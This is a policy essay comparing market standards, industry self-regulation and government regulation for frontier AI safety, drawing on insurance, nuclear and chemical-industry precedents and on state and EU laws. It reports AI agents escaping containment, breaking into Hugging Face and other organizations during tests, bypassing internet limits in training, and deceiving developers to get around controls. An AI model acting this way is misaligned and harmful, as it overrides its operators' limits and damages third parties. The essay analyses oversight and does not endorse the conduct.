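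Buyers still have to read the report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that executives need to know who did an assessment, whether those people had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Her company sells such assessments, but she warns customers not to trust them too readily. She also worries that very expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers and leave gaps in the market.

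### Insurance and its exclusions

If a certificate turns out to be wrong, its issuer suffers little more than embarrassment, but an insurer has to pay for the losses it covers. According to LawAI, a research institute, insurers try to avoid such payouts and can do so by requiring customers to follow a safety standard, charging safer customers less, auditing or monitoring customers, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's terms. For instance, an insurer could require an AIUC-1 certificate and raise the premium if the customer's AI agent did badly in a quarterly test.

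Some companies already buy this kind of cover. Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers now also cover security failures caused by AI and fraud using faked voices or videos. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes this as evidence that insurers can price the risks of a new technology before they have a long record of losses, as they did with satellite launches.

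*AI Deployment Authorisation*, a 2026 preprint, makes a stronger claim for insurance. It argues that insurers enforce discipline in dangerous industries where regulators can't keep up, and that an AI system without a certificate would be "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable." The same passage assumes that such a system would also be illegal, so the scheme doesn't rely on the market alone. The preprint also cites the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell for the point that liability deters harm only when someone can put a price on the risk and assign it to somebody.

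Insurers have had trouble pricing AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Other policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering its risks without having charged for them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by the research organization GovAI, existing insurance doesn't fit the risks of AI agents because of this accidental cover and the growing exclusions. GovAI adds that agents seem to be gaining abilities faster than reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

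A supporter of market standards could see the exclusions as evidence that the market works, because being unable to insure an agent is a useful warning to a company. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it, so the exclusions also remove the discipline that Franklin's insurance is supposed to have imposed. CSIS proposes remedies that rely heavily on government. It wants state insurance regulators to hold a working group with federal officials before the exclusions become routine, governments to license private auditors, and Congress to prepare federal support for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.

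### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even well-informed buyers with good insurance would mostly pay for safety that protects themselves. The AICPA and AIUC sensibly promise businesses a review of "business risk." AIUC-1 also includes controls on safety and harm to society, but Zeltser warns that companies can satisfy some of them with documents alone, and buyers have little reason to demand tougher tests to protect strangers.

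Supporters of private standards often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American organization whose mark appears on billions of products. UL isn't a government agency, and manufacturers pay it to test their goods, yet people trust the mark. Weil explains that this works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person whose kitchen will burn if it is faulty. Customers therefore want safe toasters, and manufacturers want a test that customers believe. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it. For example, a rogue model might attack a company without directly harming the model's developer or user.

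UL's early history also supports the case for pure customer demand less than its present does. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. They had to pay when badly wired buildings burned, so they needed honest tests whether or not the buildings' owners cared. Franklin's Philadelphia is a similarly limited precedent. Homeowners who bought fire insurance there were protecting their own houses, whereas a bank that insures itself against an AI agent's mistakes isn't protecting the other companies the agent might attack.

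Some invented figures show how this affects a decision about safety. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the buyer $200 million and outsiders $1.8 billion. The expected harm is 1% of each loss, which is $2 million for the buyer and $18 million for outsiders, or $20 million in total. A $3 million safeguard would prevent all of it.

The safeguard costs $3 million and saves society as a whole $20 million. But it is worth only $2 million to the buyer, who won't pay more than that for it. A developer that considers only this sale would lose $1 million by installing it, so the developer leaves the safeguard out. A better audit wouldn't change the decision, because a buyer who knew these exact figures would still refuse to pay the other $1 million.

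Customers had no opportunity to set terms before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them. Weil says the incident revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, the measures meant to keep the agents inside the test. An AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent that a company chooses to submit, usually so it can sell the agent to businesses. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could have covered how OpenAI manages its tests, but confirming that OpenAI had a procedure for containing agents would not have shown that the procedure could contain them.

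Companies that sell AI auditing have still cited the break-in as a reason to buy their services. Olayinka James, who launched the AI auditing company AURÄI in Lagos in November, listed it among the events that he expects to create a new profession, according to Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026). His platform monitors a business's own AI. It may do that well, but it doesn't stop another company's agents from attacking that business.

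### Reputation, liability and leverage

Supporters of market standards have three replies, and the same invented figures help show how strong each one is. The first is reputation. A developer whose agents attack a stranger may lose customers who fear the agents could harm them too. In the example, the safeguard costs the developer $1 million more than it saves. Since the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the developer would break even on the safeguard if it expected the accident to cost it another $100 million in lost profits.

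A large developer could easily lose that much if major customers left. But the customers would have to hear about the accident, blame the right company and find a better supplier. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a business that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch. An accident during testing may also worry customers less than a fault in the product they use every day. Concern for reputation probably does much more to prevent dramatic accidents with an obvious culprit than harm that is hard to trace.

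Liability is a stronger reply. If the outsiders can sue, the developer has to take some of their losses into account. It needs another $1 million of expected costs to justify the safeguard, and the outsiders' expected losses are $18 million, so it would install the safeguard if it expected to pay at least about 6% of those losses. Even an unreliable court system might achieve that. The result depends heavily on the safeguard's price, though. At $15 million, the safeguard would still be worth installing for society, but the developer would have to expect to pay about 72% of the outsiders' losses.

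The courts may fall well short of that. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that private insurance markets alone don't solve the problem of proof, because injured people often have to show that somebody was at fault, which is hard with an AI system. Access to compensation is also very unequal between countries. The class action against OpenAI over Hugging Face may clarify how American courts will treat harm from autonomous agents, but developers have to decide on safeguards before they know the answer.

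A developer also can't pay more than it has. Suppose the one in the example has only $50 million. A 1% chance of losing all of it is an expected cost of $500,000, which is half of what would persuade it to install the $3 million safeguard. The leading developers have far more money than this, but Weil argues that the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed what even they could pay. He therefore doubts that developers will voluntarily buy insurance against such harms, since the premiums would cover losses that bankruptcy would otherwise spare them. He proposes making liability insurance compulsory. Liability is also a form of government rule, enforced by courts after the damage, so a supporter of market standards who relies on it has accepted that pressure from buyers isn't enough.

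Supporters of market standards can still reply that a large customer can set terms for a whole company. Before buying anything, a bank could insist that a developer keep all its experimental agents contained, admit outside evaluators and report serious accidents within a day. Contracts under HIPAA already impose duties on companies that the hospital never deals with, so a contract can cover more than the product on sale. Such terms could have covered OpenAI's tests in July if a big enough customer had asked for them.

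A bank has some selfish reasons to ask. A developer that is careless with its tests may also be careless with the bank's data, and the bank could be the next company that an escaped agent attacks. If many large companies saw themselves as possible victims, buyers would have a reason to care about some of the $18 million in the example. But each would rather let another customer use its bargaining power. A consortium can reduce this temptation by agreeing on common terms, and AIUC-1's consortium includes more than 60 security leaders from large companies, according to Schellman. So far, the consortium has written a standard for the agents that companies deploy.

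The federal government probably has the best reason of any customer to demand safe testing, because it also answers to people outside the contract. It could make that demand through one of RAND's compliance models, in which the government authorizes developers for federal use. But supporters of market standards wanted to keep officials from gaining power over the technology, and they would lose much of that advantage if the government were the market's most demanding customer.

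## The case for industry self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation want the companies that build frontier models to write the safety rules. They argue that these companies understand the models best, can change them within days and would all suffer if one company caused a disaster. A developer can contain its experimental agents without waiting for a customer to ask or for Congress to pass a law. Self-regulation would also give officials no new power over the technology.

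### What developers know and how fast they can act

Much of the information needed for safety decisions exists only inside the company developing the AI. Its engineers can read an agent's logs, repeat a failed test and change the training that caused the problem. An outside inspector would first have to learn how the system works.

But a company can fail to act on a danger its employees know about. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

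Speed is a clearer advantage. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By September 25, the company had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). By contrast, HHS expects its overhaul of the health-data security rules to take two and a half years.

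Developers also have a selfish reason to care about each other's safety. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known hacks of 2026, but voters' reaction extended beyond OpenAI. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that more than seven in 10 voters told Quinnipiac University they prefer candidates who support stricter limits on AI.

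A hypothetical example shows why developers might agree to adopt a safeguard and then break the agreement. Suppose six developers can each spend $3 billion on a safeguard that prevents $6 billion in expected losses, which all six would otherwise share equally. A developer acting alone would pay $3 billion and save itself only $1 billion, so it would have no financial reason to act. If all six installed the safeguard, each would pay $3 billion and save $6 billion. They should therefore agree to do it together, but each could gain another $2 billion by signing the agreement and secretly not installing the safeguard if the other five complied.

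### How a company safety framework works

Leading developers set out most of their rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which tie precautions to what a model can do. Such frameworks were the core of the voluntary commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Some state laws now require such frameworks.

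A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" model could create new ones. The company then runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For cybersecurity, testers might check whether the model can break into a well-defended computer system without help.

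Under the 2025 version, before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold, it must have adequate safeguards in place. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who has access and protecting its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

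Evaluations can miss abilities that testers fail to bring out, so a company may apply safeguards before it is certain the model needs them. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

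The Astra release shows that a framework can change what a company sells, but also how much the company decides for itself. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the evaluations, judged its own safeguards sufficient and could have rewritten any of these rules. Publishing the thresholds in advance makes it more embarrassing to move them later, but that embarrassment matters little compared with the revenue from a new model.

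### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that gives these private efforts a common structure. The companies' signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

The accord has four "layers of controls and audits," which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

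- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
- **An internal checking team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
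- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
- **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

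The fourth layer could matter a lot because, if an evaluator finds a serious fault the week before a profitable release, the managers who want the release are no longer the only people who hear about it. But the accord doesn't say what the committee must do with a bad report, so the committee could still approve the release.

The accord has no penalties and no federal agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding." It sets no deadlines, names no auditors and doesn't define who qualifies as one. The companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take their word that they passed, as the National Law Review points out.

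The accord still changed the politics of outside testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience," and Eastland reports that administration officials distrusted the groups best placed to do them because of those groups' perceived ideology. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit independent evaluators, so the third layer mostly repeated that promise, though it probably required more of companies that hadn't made one.

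### Cato's defense and the Federal Trade Commission

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has given the accord a qualified defense. It likes that developers can choose auditors who don't need a government license, and that the rules can change with the technology. It also argues that audits can find a flawed process before anyone is hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court decide whether the developer was reckless or had missed a danger that nobody understood. The records could serve this purpose even if nobody enforced the accord, as long as the audits were thorough enough.

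Cato also suggests that the promises may be enforceable. Because the companies made them in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks them. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the agency has long used it against companies that break their own privacy policies. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

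The argument works well when a company plainly lies. If a developer tells business customers that an independent auditor has tested its controls when none has, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the auditor had spent two days at the company and seen very little, because the accord doesn't say how much an auditor must see. A claim to have "robust" controls would be equally hard to disprove. It's also unclear whether the accord is a recommendation or a promise. It lists what companies "should" do, which a company's lawyers would rely on, but ends by stating that the signatories "are committed to doing this," which the FTC would rely on.

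Even a successful case might cost the company little. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek civil penalties if the company violates it. A developer could also avoid such a case by openly withdrawing its promise, since customers who know about the change can't easily claim they were misled.

The FTC also might not want to enforce these promises. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Still, an FTC official confirmed the next day that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the FTC does enforce these promises, companies will have a reason to make vaguer ones, because specific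 promises are easier to break.

Cato has its own doubts about the accord. A new developer that never signed could ignore it, and establishing the four layers as a standard of care for everyone might take years of litigation. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. They had already complained in August, when the White House met the largest developers and kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Cato also worries that the accord sets no limits on how the government may punish a company.

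### What companies did with their 2023 promises

The accord is too new to have much of a record, but the White House has collected voluntary promises from AI companies before. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both these commitments and the 2026 accord.

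Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They used the commitments' own wording to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

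The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. More careful companies may have been more likely to join, so this doesn't show that joining improved them.

The scores for individual promises are more informative than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated images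 and audio, but many companies got full marks because they didn't make models that generate images or audio.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether companies did any of this because of the commitments. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and the accord has the same defect unless its signatories choose to publish their audits.

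### A pledge to pause and the pauses of 2026

Pausing development is the largest sacrifice a developer can promise. Anthropic once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for this. If a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most capable model. But competition was always going to make pausing a sacrifice, so a pledge that lapses when rivals are close applies only when the developer would lose fairly little by pausing.

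Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their work that summer. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until August 28. It announced the much broader pause in September and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

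These pauses are some evidence that competing companies will sometimes stop voluntarily, even though idle computers and researchers are expensive and rivals can use the time to catch up. But the pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies, and each company chose what to stop and for how long. Outsiders couldn't easily judge those choices, and press accounts differed even on what had prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to the agent that got around its internet limits, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

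OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-regulation. The company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests showed it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI acted on its own checks before customers had the model, and gave up the revenue from an autumn release.

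OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, because a bank wouldn't want an agent that ignores its instructions. So the decision doesn't show what a developer would do with a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

### The chemical industry and Responsible Care

Companies in older industries have also been tempted to sign agreements and ignore them. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

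Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but chose its own target. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Members assessed themselves once a year, nobody outside had to check the results, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

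King and Lenox tested whether the program worked, using the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure.

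The evidence that the program made members worse is weak. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and they warned against drawing a strong conclusion from it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than nonmembers.

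By 2002 the industry had replaced the program's old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later concluded that effective programs rely on pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

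### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation worked much better in the American nuclear industry. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends its own staff and experts from other utilities to inspect every plant about every two years. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

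In 2010, INPO's leaders told the federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. These improvements can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. But Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, also judged its self-regulation a surprising success.

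Companies with badly run plants had several reasons to follow INPO's advice. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers in a closed session at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. The grade also affects the plant's insurance premiums. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. It also twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox.

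| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | All members of the trade association | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Six companies |
| Who checks them? | The companies themselves | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Gentle pressure from other members | A low grade, costlier insurance and pressure to shut down | The accord doesn't say |
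| Which regulator stands behind it? | The EPA regulated pollution but didn't enforce the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | No federal regulator of frontier models |

Frontier AI shares some of INPO's advantages. There are few companies, their chief executives know each other, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. A nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together," and an AI executive could say much the same. INPO took time to gain its authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by making it stronger, according to a presentation on the CSIS website. AI developers could turn their regular meetings under the accord into a similar organization.

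AI developers, however, compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't have to worry about losing customers to a rival. Safety also had a more direct financial benefit for utilities, because a reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. AI developers lose money when their agents are unreliable, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may still work perfectly for paying customers.

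Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that the federal Price-Anderson Act made nuclear utilities one another's insurers, so each had money at stake in the others' safety. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement. If Anthropic had to help pay for the damage OpenAI's agents do, it would have a strong reason to demand inspections of OpenAI's tests.

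The AI developers can't easily create such penalties themselves. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts competitors from punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient. INPO could leave the harshest punishment to the NRC. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil-spill commission, praised INPO as a complement to government regulation, "not a substitute for" it. The White House accord has no comparable regulator behind it because it came from an administration that was trying to avoid new rules.

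Successful self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC now plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and Nieh has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The plan comes while INPO is having trouble recruiting the industry's newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one has joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. The others may eventually have to deal with INPO anyway, since insurers consult its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A new AI developer that ignores the White House accord faces no similar pressure from insurers.

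## The case for government regulation

A new AI developer can decline to sign the White House accord, but it has to obey a statute. Supporters of government regulation argue that only the state can bind every developer, force companies to disclose what they know, stop a dangerous release and answer to voters for the value judgments in safety rules.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called self-regulation an important first step but doubted that it would protect the public well enough. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse once people have access, and that models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. Some of these doubts came from inside the industry, since the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind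 and Microsoft, although they didn't all endorse every claim.

### What a statute can add

In the earlier example of six developers, each could gain $2 billion by secretly leaving out a safeguard that the other five installed. A law removes that temptation only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If inspectors catch half of the violators, the fine must be more than $4 billion. California's main AI safety law allows at most $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be fined once would still gain almost $2 billion. A court-enforced order to install the safeguard would work much better than a fine of that size.

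Government can compel disclosure more easily than markets or industry can. A customer can ask for a developer's test results, but the developer can refuse, and the companies that signed the accord don't have to publish their audits. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A law can require companies to report such problems, protect employees who speak up and punish false statements.

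Customers can't stop a release. A bank that distrusts a model can decline to buy it, but the model will still be available to everyone else. Only the state can order an unwilling developer to withdraw it.

Safety rules also involve choices that engineers can't settle by studying a model, such as how much harm counts as catastrophic. California, New York and Illinois treat a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators who choose badly can lose their seats, while the people who set the thresholds in a company's safety framework answer to the company. Legislators' accountability is weak because few voters follow such details, but developers offer the public nothing comparable.

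### Contracts that exist because of a law

HIPAA, the health-data law, is the usual example of a statute that makes private contracts work. A hospital signs a business associate agreement with its billing company because HIPAA requires one. The hospital would have some reason to protect its records anyway, but the requirement also gives a two-doctor clinic with no bargaining power the same basic promises that a national hospital chain gets.

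SOC 2 audits spread among software companies without a statute, which supports the case for market standards by showing that customers can create demand for audits. But a company whose customers never ask for a SOC 2 report doesn't need one. Congress evidently didn't think contracts were enough for health data, since it made vendors directly liable in 2009.

Congress could copy this arrangement by forbidding banks and hospitals to use a frontier model unless its developer had signed standard terms on testing and incident reports. But those contracts would not bind a developer that had no such customers yet. Existing laws avoid this problem by putting duties directly on developers.

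### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of its risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects safety staff from retaliation for reporting a serious danger. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

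Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks the promises in its own framework now risks a lawsuit from the attorney general as well as damage to its reputation. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it later. To drop a pledge, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of this. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details. The developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The state's Department of Financial Services will run the program and can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency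 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents and then publish the report with any permitted redactions.

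The Illinois audit is better than asking the public to trust a company's account of itself. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could get a good report.

The European Union's AI Act imposes more direct duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which it presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also notify the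 Commission about such models, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the duties begin? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who has the main duties? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
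| How soon must they report a serious incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who checks? | State officials review incident reports | An office in the state's financial regulator reviews incident reports | An auditor that the developer hires every year, and state officials | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
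| Can officials order a model off the market? | The law gives them no such power | The law gives them no such power | The law gives them no such power | The Commission can |

The American fines are small. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the state laws' threshold for a large developer, earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million until late amendments cut the maximum, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, PYMNTS reported.

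The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also raises doubts about what developers must report. SB 53 was already in force, and its list of critical safety incidents covers certain failures that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion generally qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that the law didn't require a report. The California State Assembly noted that lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so officials may not hear about some of the near misses that would help them prevent a disaster.

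### Permission before release

New York's original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended version that became law has no such ban.

Under a stronger system, a developer would need government permission before releasing a model. The Trump administration considered this in early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, the National Law Review reported.

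A drug company can't sell a new drug until it persuades regulators, mainly through human trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Under the state AI laws, a developer with unclear evidence can publish its assessment and release the model anyway. An approval system would block the release until the evidence was clear, which would give developers a strong reason to produce better evidence.

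But it is much harder to say what an AI developer would have to prove. A drug has a stated use and a known group of patients, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things its developer never planned. A model might pass every hacking test and still help someone make a biological weapon. Approval at release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Anderljung and colleagues recognized that the government might need to license development as well as release, but that would give officials much more power over research.

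The administration retreated within weeks. In early June, Trump signed a "scaled-back" order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. Government testers might find a serious problem in that month, but a request for access doesn't give them the power to refuse a release.

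Some members of Congress have since proposed powers to intervene after a danger appears. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two such bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's work, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their systems. Emergency powers like these interfere less with ordinary releases, but officials have to recognize the danger in time. In September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax," so he may be reluctant to see them used.

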